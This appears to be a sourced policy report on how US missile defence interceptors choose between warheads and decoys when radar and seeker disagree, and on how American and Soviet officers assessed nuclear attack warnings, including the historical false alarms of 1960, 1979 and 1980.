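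The seeker can measure how bright each point is in several infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates. It cannot make out shapes until the last second or two, which is too late to change targets. Wright cites a design for an advanced kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the force of gravity, which would move it only 20 metres in one second.

At that acceleration, switching between two objects 2 km apart takes at least 10 seconds and requires a change in sideways speed of about 400 metres per second. If the interceptor switches a minute before impact, it needs a change of only 33 metres per second. Waiting for better data therefore leaves less time to switch and increases the fuel needed. In November 2020, a ship-launched interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles hit a warhead from an intercontinental-range missile. Although the conditions were highly favourable,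 the agency's director said the interceptor had to steer farther sideways than in any earlier test.

The seeker also has a narrow view, which Wright assumes to be one degree wide. Two objects 2 km apart no longer both fit in that view once the seeker is within about 115 km of them, or 15 seconds from impact at the 2001 test's speed. After that, the seeker can observe only one at a time.

### Which ranking to follow

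Suppose a threat complex contains four objects. The radar gives object A a 60% chance of being the warhead, B 30% and the other two 5% each. The seeker gives A 20%, B 60% and the others 10% each.

Following the radar's ranking means aiming at A. The radar has observed the objects for longer and can measure their size and motion, and using its ranking lets the kill vehicle start steering early. But the seeker still has to identify which of the points of light it detects is A, and a matching error could send the kill vehicle to another object.

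Trusting the seeker means aiming at B. This avoids the matching problem, because the seeker measures the same object that the kill vehicle is steering towards. But the seeker has only about a minute of brightness readings, which the software compares with stored predictions of what a warhead looks like. Those predictions may be wrong if the attacker has disguised the warhead.

If all four objects were equally likely at the start, combining the rankings with Bayes' rule gives B a probability of 58% and A 39%. This method uses all the evidence, but it depends on a working communications link and on correctly pairing the objects the radar sees with those the seeker sees. Maurer and colleagues found that combining sensors allowed faster identification even when each sensor was good on its own.

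The remaining option is to fire at both A and B. The table below assumes that the combined probabilities are right and that each interceptor independently has a 55% chance of destroying the object it aims at. The 55% figure is roughly GMD's success rate in flight tests.

| Choice | Interceptors | Chance that at least one aims at the warhead | Chance of destroying the warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the radar and fire at A | 1 | 39% | 21% |
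| Follow the seeker or the combined ranking and fire at B | 1 | 58% | 32% |
| Fire everything at B | 4 | 58% | 56% |
| Fire two at A and two at B | 4 | 97% | 77% |
| Fire four at A and four at B | 8 | 97% | 93% |

Four interceptors are much more effective when split between A and B. But identical kill vehicles with the same data would probably all choose B, so the control centre would have to assign them different objects.

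The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. Each interceptor costs about $70 million, so the eight in the last row of the table would cost $560 million for one incoming missile. Against ten missiles, each with one convincing decoy, firing four per object would take 80 interceptors, but GMD has 44. The table may also be too optimistic, because extra interceptors add little if they all share a design flaw.

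A defender could save interceptors with a tactic called shoot-look-shoot, which means firing, checking the result and firing again only if the warhead survived. The check takes time, and the warhead travels more than 300 km every minute. It also requires a sensor that can identify what the interceptor hit. The US Missile Defense Agency has put simple infrared detectors on commercial satellites to pick up the flash of a collision. The American Physical Society thinks these might distinguish a warhead from a light balloon, but is less sure that they could distinguish it from part of a rocket. As of the society's 2025 study, the agency had never tested shoot-look-shoot with its Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system.

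The next interceptor, which the agency plans to field from 2028, will carry several kill vehicles. One rocket could then attack both A and B, although this would not help the defence tell which was the warhead.

### The failed test of January 2010

On 31 January 2010, the agency tried to intercept a target missile over the Pacific in a test called FTG-06. The Sea-Based X-band Radar was the only radar guiding the interceptor, which missed. In the previous intercept test, in December 2008, data from four radars had contributed to a hit, according to *Sensors*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

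SpaceNews reported that the agency initially blamed the radar, saying it had not performed as planned while the target and interceptor had flown as intended. Later that year the agency's director, Patrick O'Reilly, told senators about two failures. Inside Defense quoted him as saying that the radar "stopped transmitting at a certain point in time" and that a new type of kill vehicle had also developed a problem. DOT&E confirmed that both had malfunctioned and left the details to a classified report.

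Geoffrey Forden's *Don't Let Your Rocket Chuff You* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) explains the radar's problem differently. Forden wrote that the target's solid-fuel engine had "chuffed", meaning its flame repeatedly went out and relit, and that this apparently changed what the radar observed. Forden's detailed explanation, which he called a guess, was that the engine could have thrown out a cloud of unburnt fuel lumps containing aluminium, and that this cloud could have hidden the warhead from the radar just as the warhead and decoys separated. In his simulation, the cloud took a lower path and moved ahead of the warhead.

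Forden cites a 1999 briefing by Lincoln Laboratory, an American military research centre, that already listed such fuel debris as a possible source of confusion. The laboratory expected radar to distinguish the short lumps from a longer warhead.

In both accounts the radar contributed to the failure, but stopping transmission is a different problem from receiving confusing echoes. Both could be true if the debris upset the radar's software, but O'Reilly's quoted explanation did not mention debris. O'Reilly's statement that transmission stopped is better evidence than Forden's account, because Forden was working from outside the programme.

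Both the radar and the kill vehicle failed in FTG-06, so the test provides little evidence about how an interceptor handles conflicting rankings. When the agency repeated the test that December, it reported that the radar and all other sensors had worked as planned (Missile Defense Agency (2010)). The interceptor missed again, and Defense Daily reported that the agency had traced the failure to a design issue in the new kill vehicle.

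### What the kill vehicles had to distinguish

The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 GMD intercept tests since 1999. The Missile Defense Agency also counts as a success a 2006 test in which the interceptor grazed the target without destroying the warhead.

Most of the failures that Wright describes came from equipment faults, such as a kill vehicle that did not separate from its rocket. Wright attributes none to the choice of a wrong object. This would be stronger evidence of good discrimination if the choices had been difficult, but the objects generally looked very different to the seeker:

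| Test | Decoys | Infrared brightness compared with the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | One balloon, 2.2 metres wide | About 6 times as bright |
| July and December 2001 | One balloon, 1.7 metres wide | Probably more than 3 times as bright |
| March and October 2002 | One large balloon and two small ones | Large balloon about 3 times as bright, small ones a half to a third as bright |
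| 2006 and 2007 | None | Not applicable |
| December 2008 | Balloons failed to deploy | Not applicable |
| 2014 | Apparently two | No figures, but the agency rated the discrimination task near its minimum level |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

The kill vehicles also had advance information about the objects' appearance. In the 1999 test, the seeker first detected the balloon on its own, and the software recognised that it was not the warhead. In a July 2000 test, a balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who ran the agency's predecessor, said on camera, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so the test did not show whether the misshapen balloon would have misled it.

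Wright found another simplification in the July 2001 test. The target missile seems to have released its objects so that they lined up as seen from the kill vehicle, which kept them in its narrow field of view until late in the approach. An attacker would have good reason to spread them out.

### The dispute over the decoys

Wright argues that these tests do not show whether GMD could find a warhead in a real attack, when the attacker would control what the objects look like. In two early flights, in 1997 and 1998, the kill vehicle only observed the objects and could not distinguish some of them from the mock warhead. According to Wright, later tests left out the decoys that had proved difficult.

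The American Physical Society makes a similar criticism. As of 2021, no GMD test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. The agency also timed the successful tests so that sunlight lit the target against a dark background. It is not publicly known whether any test has used a tumbling warhead, whose flickering brightness would be harder for a seeker to follow.

Starting with easy decoys was defensible. The early tests were mainly meant to show that an interceptor could hit a target at such speeds, and decoys that were harder to tell from the target could have made a failure more difficult to interpret. That argument is weaker for a system that has been in service for two decades.

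When the first version of the American Physical Society's study appeared in 2022, agency spokesman Robert Carver responded in Breaking Defense (*No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats*, 2022). He said that GMD had faced intercontinental-range targets with countermeasures in two operationally realistic tests since 2017, and that the three interceptors used had identified and destroyed both warheads.

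One of those was the 2017 test in the table, in which the decoy appeared much dimmer than the warhead. Carver and Wright could therefore both be right, because the target could have carried countermeasures that were easy to recognise. The Pentagon's test office likewise said GMD had demonstrated that it could defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures".

Missile defence officials have also long argued that outside studies rely on old or inaccurate data because the best data are classified, and that safety concerns limit how realistic a test can be. Frederick Lamb, who chaired the study, answered that public information was enough to judge the general technical and policy questions.

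The argument resumed in October 2025 over a film that depicted a GMD failure. In a letter, Senator Markey's office cited a 55% success rate from the American Physical Society's study and quoted press reports of an internal agency memo with the figure "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The two figures cover different periods. The last failure in Wright's list was in July 2013, and the later totals imply that all four tests between then and the 2025 study succeeded. Four successes are too few to establish high reliability, since a system that worked only 47% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding four times in a row. Neither percentage measures how well GMD would cope with convincing decoys.

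### The 2025 study's conclusion

The American Physical Society concludes that GMD may provide some protection against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. It does not expect the system to reliably stop a more capable North Korean attack within 15 years. Better engineering could make the interceptors more dependable, but telling warheads from decoys would remain a problem.

The study cites a remedy that the US National Academies proposed in 2012. X-band radars and infrared sensors would observe the same objects for long periods and stay in contact with the kill vehicle, which would give software more time to resolve a disagreement. The agency chose instead to improve the existing system and add a large radar in Alaska. That radar can follow several missiles at once, but with less resolution than an X-band radar.

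The main disagreement is over what North Korea could put on its missiles. Effective decoys are well within its reach, according to the study, and American intelligence agencies predicted in 1999 that countries like North Korea would have countermeasures by the time they tested long-range missiles. In June 2024, North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggests that the test failed. North Korea has not publicly demonstrated advanced countermeasures on an intercontinental missile, so the study's pessimistic conclusion is based mainly on physics and on what other countries have built.

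### What outsiders cannot judge

Public descriptions of GMD do not give the rule its software follows when the radar and seeker disagree. Outsiders also lack the stored predictions of how warheads and decoys should look, and details of the decoys that potential attackers have developed. Maurer and colleagues used generic sensors to avoid disclosing how real ones perform. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, studied midcourse discrimination in 2010. Its full report is classified, but the agency later released a summary, which the Federation of American Scientists described.

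Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how often the radar and seeker would rank the objects differently, or how often the software would then choose correctly. People with access to secret data might not know either. In a 2021 assessment quoted by the American Physical Society, the Pentagon's test office found that the agency's simulations lagged behind realistic threats in how they modelled countermeasures and debris, and were not good enough to quantify the system's effectiveness.

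## What must happen before a nuclear attack warning is treated as real?

The American procedure for assessing a nuclear attack warning uses dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, normally infrared and radar. A sunlit cloud or an echo from the Moon should therefore cause a false detection in only one of them. The procedure depends on waiting for the second sensor. Officers assessing a warning can sometimes do this, whereas an interceptor has to aim at something within minutes, however poor the evidence about its target.

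Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a US Space Force directive, states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Soviet leaders could prepare to retaliate after a sensor alarm, but they planned to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching anything.

### Detection, discrimination and notification

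In September 2011, US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, issued a 111-page manual on missile warning called Strategic Instruction 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a partly censored copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request, and its director, Peter Hayes, examined it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). Hayes notes that newer rules may have superseded it. Some details have certainly changed, since by 2022 the missile warning centres came under US Space Command instead.

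The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from background noise, such as auroras and solar glare, and from satellites already in orbit. Discrimination means deciding whether the event threatens the United States or its allies, based mainly on where the missile was launched and where it is heading. In missile defence, the same term concerns decoys. Notification means sending the result to command centres by computer or voice.

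A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles (185 km) of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies elsewhere. If sensors report a Russian test missile heading for a Russian test range, the detection is correct, but discrimination should then classify the missile as harmless.

In each task, operators can trade off performance against the rate of false reports, but according to the instruction, no setting will eliminate false reports completely.

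Commanders also need to know in advance whether a second sensor type could confirm a launch. Strategic Command therefore rates the infrared and radar networks by how much of a defined threat area each one covers. Coverage below 25% is rated red, 25% to 74.9% yellow, and 75% or more green. These ratings are used to judge where dual phenomenology, or confirmation by two different sensor types, is possible.

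Even when both networks are rated green, large areas may be visible to only one of them. If each network covers 75% of the same area and their blind spots don't overlap, only half the area is visible to both. Only one network could detect a launch in the remaining half, so the lack of a second report would not be evidence of a false alarm.

The commander of NORAD, not the sensor crews, decides whether the country is under attack. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Other regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command assessed attacks on American spacecraft and nuclear explosions in space, and took over any assessment that another command could not make. Officers also had to assess every nuclear explosion separately, even if they had already judged earlier ones real.

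The decision to fire interceptors is separate from the assessment of a warning. According to *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015), the president had delegated that decision to US Northern Command, and Strategic Command had no authority to fire the interceptors.

Sensor reports reach the command centres by several routes at once, including a fast one that would probably not survive an attack and a slower one that is more likely to. Software deletes duplicate messages so that one satellite's report does not look like two. If the data lines or the computers at NORAD's underground base in Colorado fail, sensor crews report by voice.

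### Certainty for nuclear attack, speed for shorter-range missiles

The instruction sets different priorities for two kinds of warning. Strategic missile warning, which covers a long-range nuclear attack, must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theatre warning alerts forces in one region, such as the Korean peninsula, to shorter-range missiles that may arrive within a few minutes. Commanders there follow a policy called "assured" warning, under which crews report as fast as possible and accept that more of the reports will be false.

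Soldiers lose a little time if they take shelter because of a false alarm, but they may die if a warning of a real missile comes too late.

For theatre warning, a region gets a green rating only if two infrared satellites can view all of it from different directions. This stereo coverage helps locate missiles and distinguish them from sunlit clouds, but it is not dual phenomenology, because both satellites detect heat.

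An operator in the theatre system normally has to take two separate actions to release a launch message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. Because the same operator can take both actions, the rule guards against accidental release but does little to correct a mistaken judgement.

The crew then opens a voice conference and announces which country the launch came from and, where local rules require it, which areas are at risk. The Missile Warning Center and the forces in the region join the call at the same time. The center must determine whether the launch is real and then read out a summary. Regional forces therefore hear the first report before anyone outside the crew has checked it.

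If the report turns out to be false, the crew must immediately send a cancellation message over the data network and announce the cancellation in the voice conference. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew must stop them, if necessary by shutting down the systems that distribute them. The rules also cover other mistakes. For example, a crew that reports one missile under two track numbers must cancel one of the numbers.

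These cancellation rules apply to the theatre system. The strategic system uses a more elaborate series of conferences, and officers can dismiss a report by ending the process at any stage.

The two systems are less separate than their rules suggest, because they use the same infrared satellites and the same main ground station in Colorado. Hayes worries that a mistake about a regional missile could now spread through the strategic system within seconds or minutes. He says specialists in the 1980s took some comfort from the looser links between regional commands, which would have dampened such errors. His concern is a reasonable inference from how the systems connect, though he doesn't cite a case of an error spreading this way.

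Hayes also objects to the instruction's repeated demand for "unambiguous" information. He argues that real information is usually degraded, so basing procedures and decisions on the assumption that it will be clear is "likely often misleading if not delusional". The instruction partly supports him, since it states that false reports are unavoidable and lists several ways crews may get a report wrong.

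It seems fair to read "unambiguous" as the standard a warning must meet before leaders rely on it, and dual phenomenology as the way officers try to meet that standard. But this standard offers little help when the evidence stays mixed and time is running out. It could also do harm if a president assumed that any warning that gets through the system must be clear.

### The conference ladder

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes three kinds of conference that American officers used at the time to handle uncertain warnings. Each involved more senior people than the one before.

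The first was the missile display conference, which a duty officer at any of four command posts could call when the screens showed a possible threat. The posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. NORAD's staff telephoned the sensor site to ask whether the screens there also showed the launch. Other staff checked whether the object was one of more than 4,000 already in orbit, whether the Sun was unusually active, and whether intelligence had predicted a missile test.

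If the site's screens showed nothing, the fault was probably in the communications link or in NORAD's computers. NORAD's commander then ended the conference while technicians traced the problem. If the site's screens matched NORAD's, the commander called a threat assessment conference.

This second conference brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order precautions, such as preparing bombers to take off. NORAD's commander had to state either high or low confidence that the attack was real, and high confidence required detection by more than one type of sensor.

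The third was the missile attack conference, which added the president. Nobody had ever called one when Marsh wrote her thesis, which is inconsistent about how much confidence was required. One passage sets the requirement at high confidence, but in her timelines NORAD's commander could call the conference with low confidence if radar had not yet confirmed the launch. The difference determines whether the president would have had to consider retaliation on evidence from only one type of sensor.

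NORAD gave Marsh these yearly totals:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences to evaluate possible threats, and only six events went on to a threat assessment conference. By 1983 they were evaluating about five possible threats a week. Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors that operators were still calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria for calling a conference. The increase is therefore not evidence that the system was becoming less reliable.

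The fall to zero after 1980 is also hard to interpret. Marsh credits greater care after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but she also says that NORAD had changed its procedure, so that its commander would now probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm the launch. Some events that would once have led to a threat assessment conference may therefore have ended one step earlier.

Marsh writes that the sensor sites had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but other records contradict this. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that a radar in Oregon prompted one of the conferences in October 1979 by misidentifying an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1980), describes another conference,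 which followed real launches from the Kuril Islands area in March 1980. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

A telephone call to the site would not have settled either case, because the sensors had detected real objects. The uncertainty was about the object's identity in 1979 and the missile's destination in 1980.

No comparable public count appears to exist for recent years. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado ground station, and notes that hundreds may be fired in a single day during a war.

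### When infrared reports a launch and radar is silent

A call to the sensor site can expose a fault between the site and NORAD, but it cannot replace a second type of sensor. If sunlight on a cloud causes a false detection by an infrared satellite, the ground station receives the same misleading data as NORAD, so its crew may well confirm the report.

Assessors therefore have to wait until a real missile would have risen above a radar's horizon. In Marsh's model, the satellite's first alert comes within 30 seconds of launch, and a fuller report giving the launch point and direction follows within two minutes of launch. A radar detects the missile 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on the missile's path.

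If the ground station confirms the infrared report, NORAD's commander can call a threat assessment conference before any radar has detected the missile, but can express only low confidence. Staff keep following the possible launch until a second sensor type confirms it or the signal disappears.

Meanwhile, they can take steps that are easy to reverse. Commanders can recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, so bombers can take off to escape an attack and wait at holding points.

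Marsh thought a warning was easier to believe if it showed many missiles, since a real attack would probably be massive. A single missile was harder to judge because a natural event or a faulty component could easily produce one. This reasoning helps identify false alarms caused by sunlit clouds and stray satellites, but corrupted data can show any number of missiles, as the training simulation did in 1979.

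How long officers can wait depends mainly on where the missile came from. Marsh allowed three to six minutes for sending a launch order and carrying it out, which gives these times:

| | Intercontinental missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine-launched missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Full infrared report | 2 minutes after launch | 2 minutes after launch |
| Radar detection | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch | 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch |
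| Latest time for the president to order retaliation before impact | 24 to 27 minutes after launch | 6 to 9 minutes after launch |
| Time left for the president after radar detection and a 30-second assessment | 14 to 21 minutes | 0 to 3 minutes |

Waiting for radar to confirm an intercontinental missile takes a few minutes but still leaves time to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, radar confirmation may come too late for the United States to launch before impact. The president would then have to act on infrared data alone or accept that the first warheads might land before any American missile launched.

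Waiting alone can also show whether a warning is real. If the system predicts an impact in ten minutes and nothing has exploded after fifteen, the launch was probably not real.

Marsh distinguishes two American policy options. Under what she calls "launch on warning", the president could order some of the threatened missiles to launch after a low-confidence report from one type of sensor. Under "launch under attack", which she gives as American policy in 1985, the president would need confirmation from both types of sensor and a predicted impact on friendly territory before ordering that launch. Both options are launch on warning in the ordinary sense of launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence before any warhead has exploded.

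High confidence in a warning required data from a second type of sensor, but this requirement did not physically prevent a launch. In Marsh's account, the president could have decided without the second type, although she expected any president "with peaceful intentions" to wait. She concludes in her thesis that accidental nuclear war is very unlikely if the president waits for both types and much more likely otherwise. She assumes that false alarms in the two systems are independent.

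### The Soviet procedure

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives two main reasons. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, so Soviet commanders expected to have weapons left after an attack. The Soviet Union also lacked radars outside its territory that could detect American missiles early. Satellites could later provide independent confirmation, but in Podvig's view they did not add significantly to the time available for a decision.

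Soviet planners chose instead to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig reconstructs the procedure largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and some details remain uncertain. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system generated an alarm and graded it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". It probably sent some alarms to the General Staff automatically, while officers at lower command centres were still evaluating them.
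2. Once the General Staff's command centre had validated the alarm, its duty officer set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they used special terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" known as Cheget, to send a preliminary command. This activated the links that could carry a launch order. In peacetime those links were off, so the missile forces could not physically carry out such an order.
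4. The General Staff then waited for proof of the attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch, but they did not have to. They might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

A false alarm could therefore have led to a preliminary command without leading to war. Podvig argues that in September 1983 the General Staff would have done no more than issue this command, even if it had believed the satellite warning of an American attack.

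The weakness of this approach was that the first explosions might kill the leaders or cut their communications. The preliminary command therefore also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. The Perimeter system could then launch special missiles that transmitted the order directly to the silos. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic version, often called the Dead Hand, but documents from the time indicate that it never operated.

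In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still in progress. Its engineers strengthened the silos so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Podvig calls this "launch from under attack", which is easily confused with Marsh's term. The Soviet version still required nuclear explosions before a launch order, while the American version required only detection by two types of sensor.

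Waiting for a nuclear explosion in a Soviet city protects against false alarms much better than waiting for a radar track, because a sunlit cloud or misidentified research rocket cannot cause such an explosion. But it means accepting enormous losses before responding to a real attack, and it works only if enough weapons survive. One Soviet document estimated that about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

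### Russia and China today

Russia's published policy now allows launch on warning. In the 2020 version of its nuclear doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way to attack Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which Podvig takes to include aircraft and cruise missiles. He notes that the doctrine does not explicitly require the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

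These documents show that Russia wants other countries to think it might launch on warning, but not that its officers have dropped the older procedure. Podvig suggests the wording may be meant to make an attacker less certain of the outcome. He expects the basic procedure to have stayed much the same, because the reasons for the Soviet choice still apply. He also warns that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

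The phrase "reliable data" does not specify whether infrared and radar must agree. That could matter because Podvig's count in late 2025 suggested that Russia had only one working satellite. If so, radar may be the only source of warning for much of the day.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. The promise does not clearly rule out launch on warning, because China could regard a launch after detecting an incoming attack as retaliation. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have said since 2020 that China is moving towards such a posture, which China calls "early warning counterstrike", supported by infrared satellites and large ground radars. These are a rival's assessments, and they contain more information about the forces China is building than about what its officers would do if radar and infrared sensors disagreed.

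## What happened when one source reported an attack and others did not?

American, Soviet and Russian officers have received a warning of a missile attack several times that their other sources did not support. The American cases of 1979 and 1980 are the best documented, because the US government has declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time. The Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs and interviews.

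### The Moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported to NORAD, with 99.9% certainty, a massive Soviet attack (Wright, 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). The radar had picked up echoes from the rising Moon.

*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study by Ray, records that the site had begun initial operation only four days earlier. Its four huge fixed antennas swept two flat beams across the sky, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizontal, and a computer estimated a missile's path from the echoes. The rising Moon would have passed through both beams. The original plan had included tracking radars, which follow one object at a time and would have reduced false alarms, but the Air Force had postponed them to save money.

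No second sensor could confirm or contradict the report. The next radar site, in Alaska, was unfinished, and the first Defense Support Program satellites were about ten years away. The 99.9% figure was therefore based on one radar and on its designers' list of possible false echoes. According to Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirements mentioned meteors and atmospheric effects but not the Moon.

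A better clue was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day, which made an attack on the United States hard to believe (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). NORAD went to its highest alert level before officials traced the report to the Moon, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says officials understood the mistake quickly but does not give a time.

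Thule gained a tracking radar in 1961. The Air Force had approved it two months before the false alarm, so it was not a response to that event.

### A radar in Oregon, October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles (about 280 km) off Oregon.

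In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo written later that day, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the rules called for a more senior conference, which would have included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) The duty officer considered convening it but did not, because no other radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom described hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained. His memo does not mention the infrared satellites, which should have detected a real missile's plume.

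Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a Soviet object falling out of orbit could explain the alarm, but that further investigation had made this look less likely. The radar's software was also supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body without expressing doubt. The two senators had investigated the false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, but their public report gives no evidence for this explanation.

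Another American radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The track was accurate, but the object was falling space debris. High confidence in a radar track therefore does not justify high confidence that the object is a missile.

The Oregon radar was an old model, which the Air Force already planned to replace with PAVE PAWS.

### Test data on the warning screens, November 1979

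On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) explained the false alarm in detail to President Jimmy Carter. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote most of the explanation.

The infrared satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could check this themselves because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. They noticed contradictions in less than a minute, and NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, the middle of three conference levels. Its participants judged the report of an attack false less than six minutes after the first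 alarm.

Meanwhile, ten fighters took off. So did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without Carter on board.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that the crews of land-based missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account if the crews took no further action. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, contradicts Brown, writing that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he also had access to the commands' reports, so his account seems more reliable.

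A story often told about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls on 9 November, but Forden puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The false alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and involved similar jumps in the number of missiles reported. Either the calls came that night or Gates's account mixes up details of the two events.

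NORAD's investigators knew that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had reached the live warning system, but after four months they could not reproduce the exact failure. Although newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure.

Brown assured Carter that this could not happen again, because NORAD would no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Yet test data reached the live system twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site that was not yet in service treated a simulated missile as real. The next day, a ground station in Australia sent out satellite test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position.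 According to one memo, the operator in Australia was at fault, but according to another, the cause was a mistaken order from Colorado.

Officers recognised both errors almost at once, and no forces reacted. A general was monitoring each test from NORAD, and everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice.

The lasting remedy was a separate test centre, which began operating in September 1980. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but had been refused for lack of funds.

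### Soviet missiles near the Kuril Islands, March 1980

The threat assessment conference of March 1980 began after sensors correctly detected missiles that Soviet submarines were firing in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The predicted landing area for one missile stretched as far as Oregon.

No other sensor contradicted the report. The uncertainty was about where the missiles would land, because a missile's possible landing area is large early in its flight and shrinks as sensors track it. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

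By then the Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the president's emergency aircraft had started to taxi. Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it. He recommended no changes.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next false alarm came from the equipment that carried NORAD's messages to other command posts. Brown described it to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the senators' report adds some details. Events on 3 June unfolded as follows:

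| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, and it soon reaches 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Bomber crews receive orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 minutes | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
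| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | The bomber alert ends |

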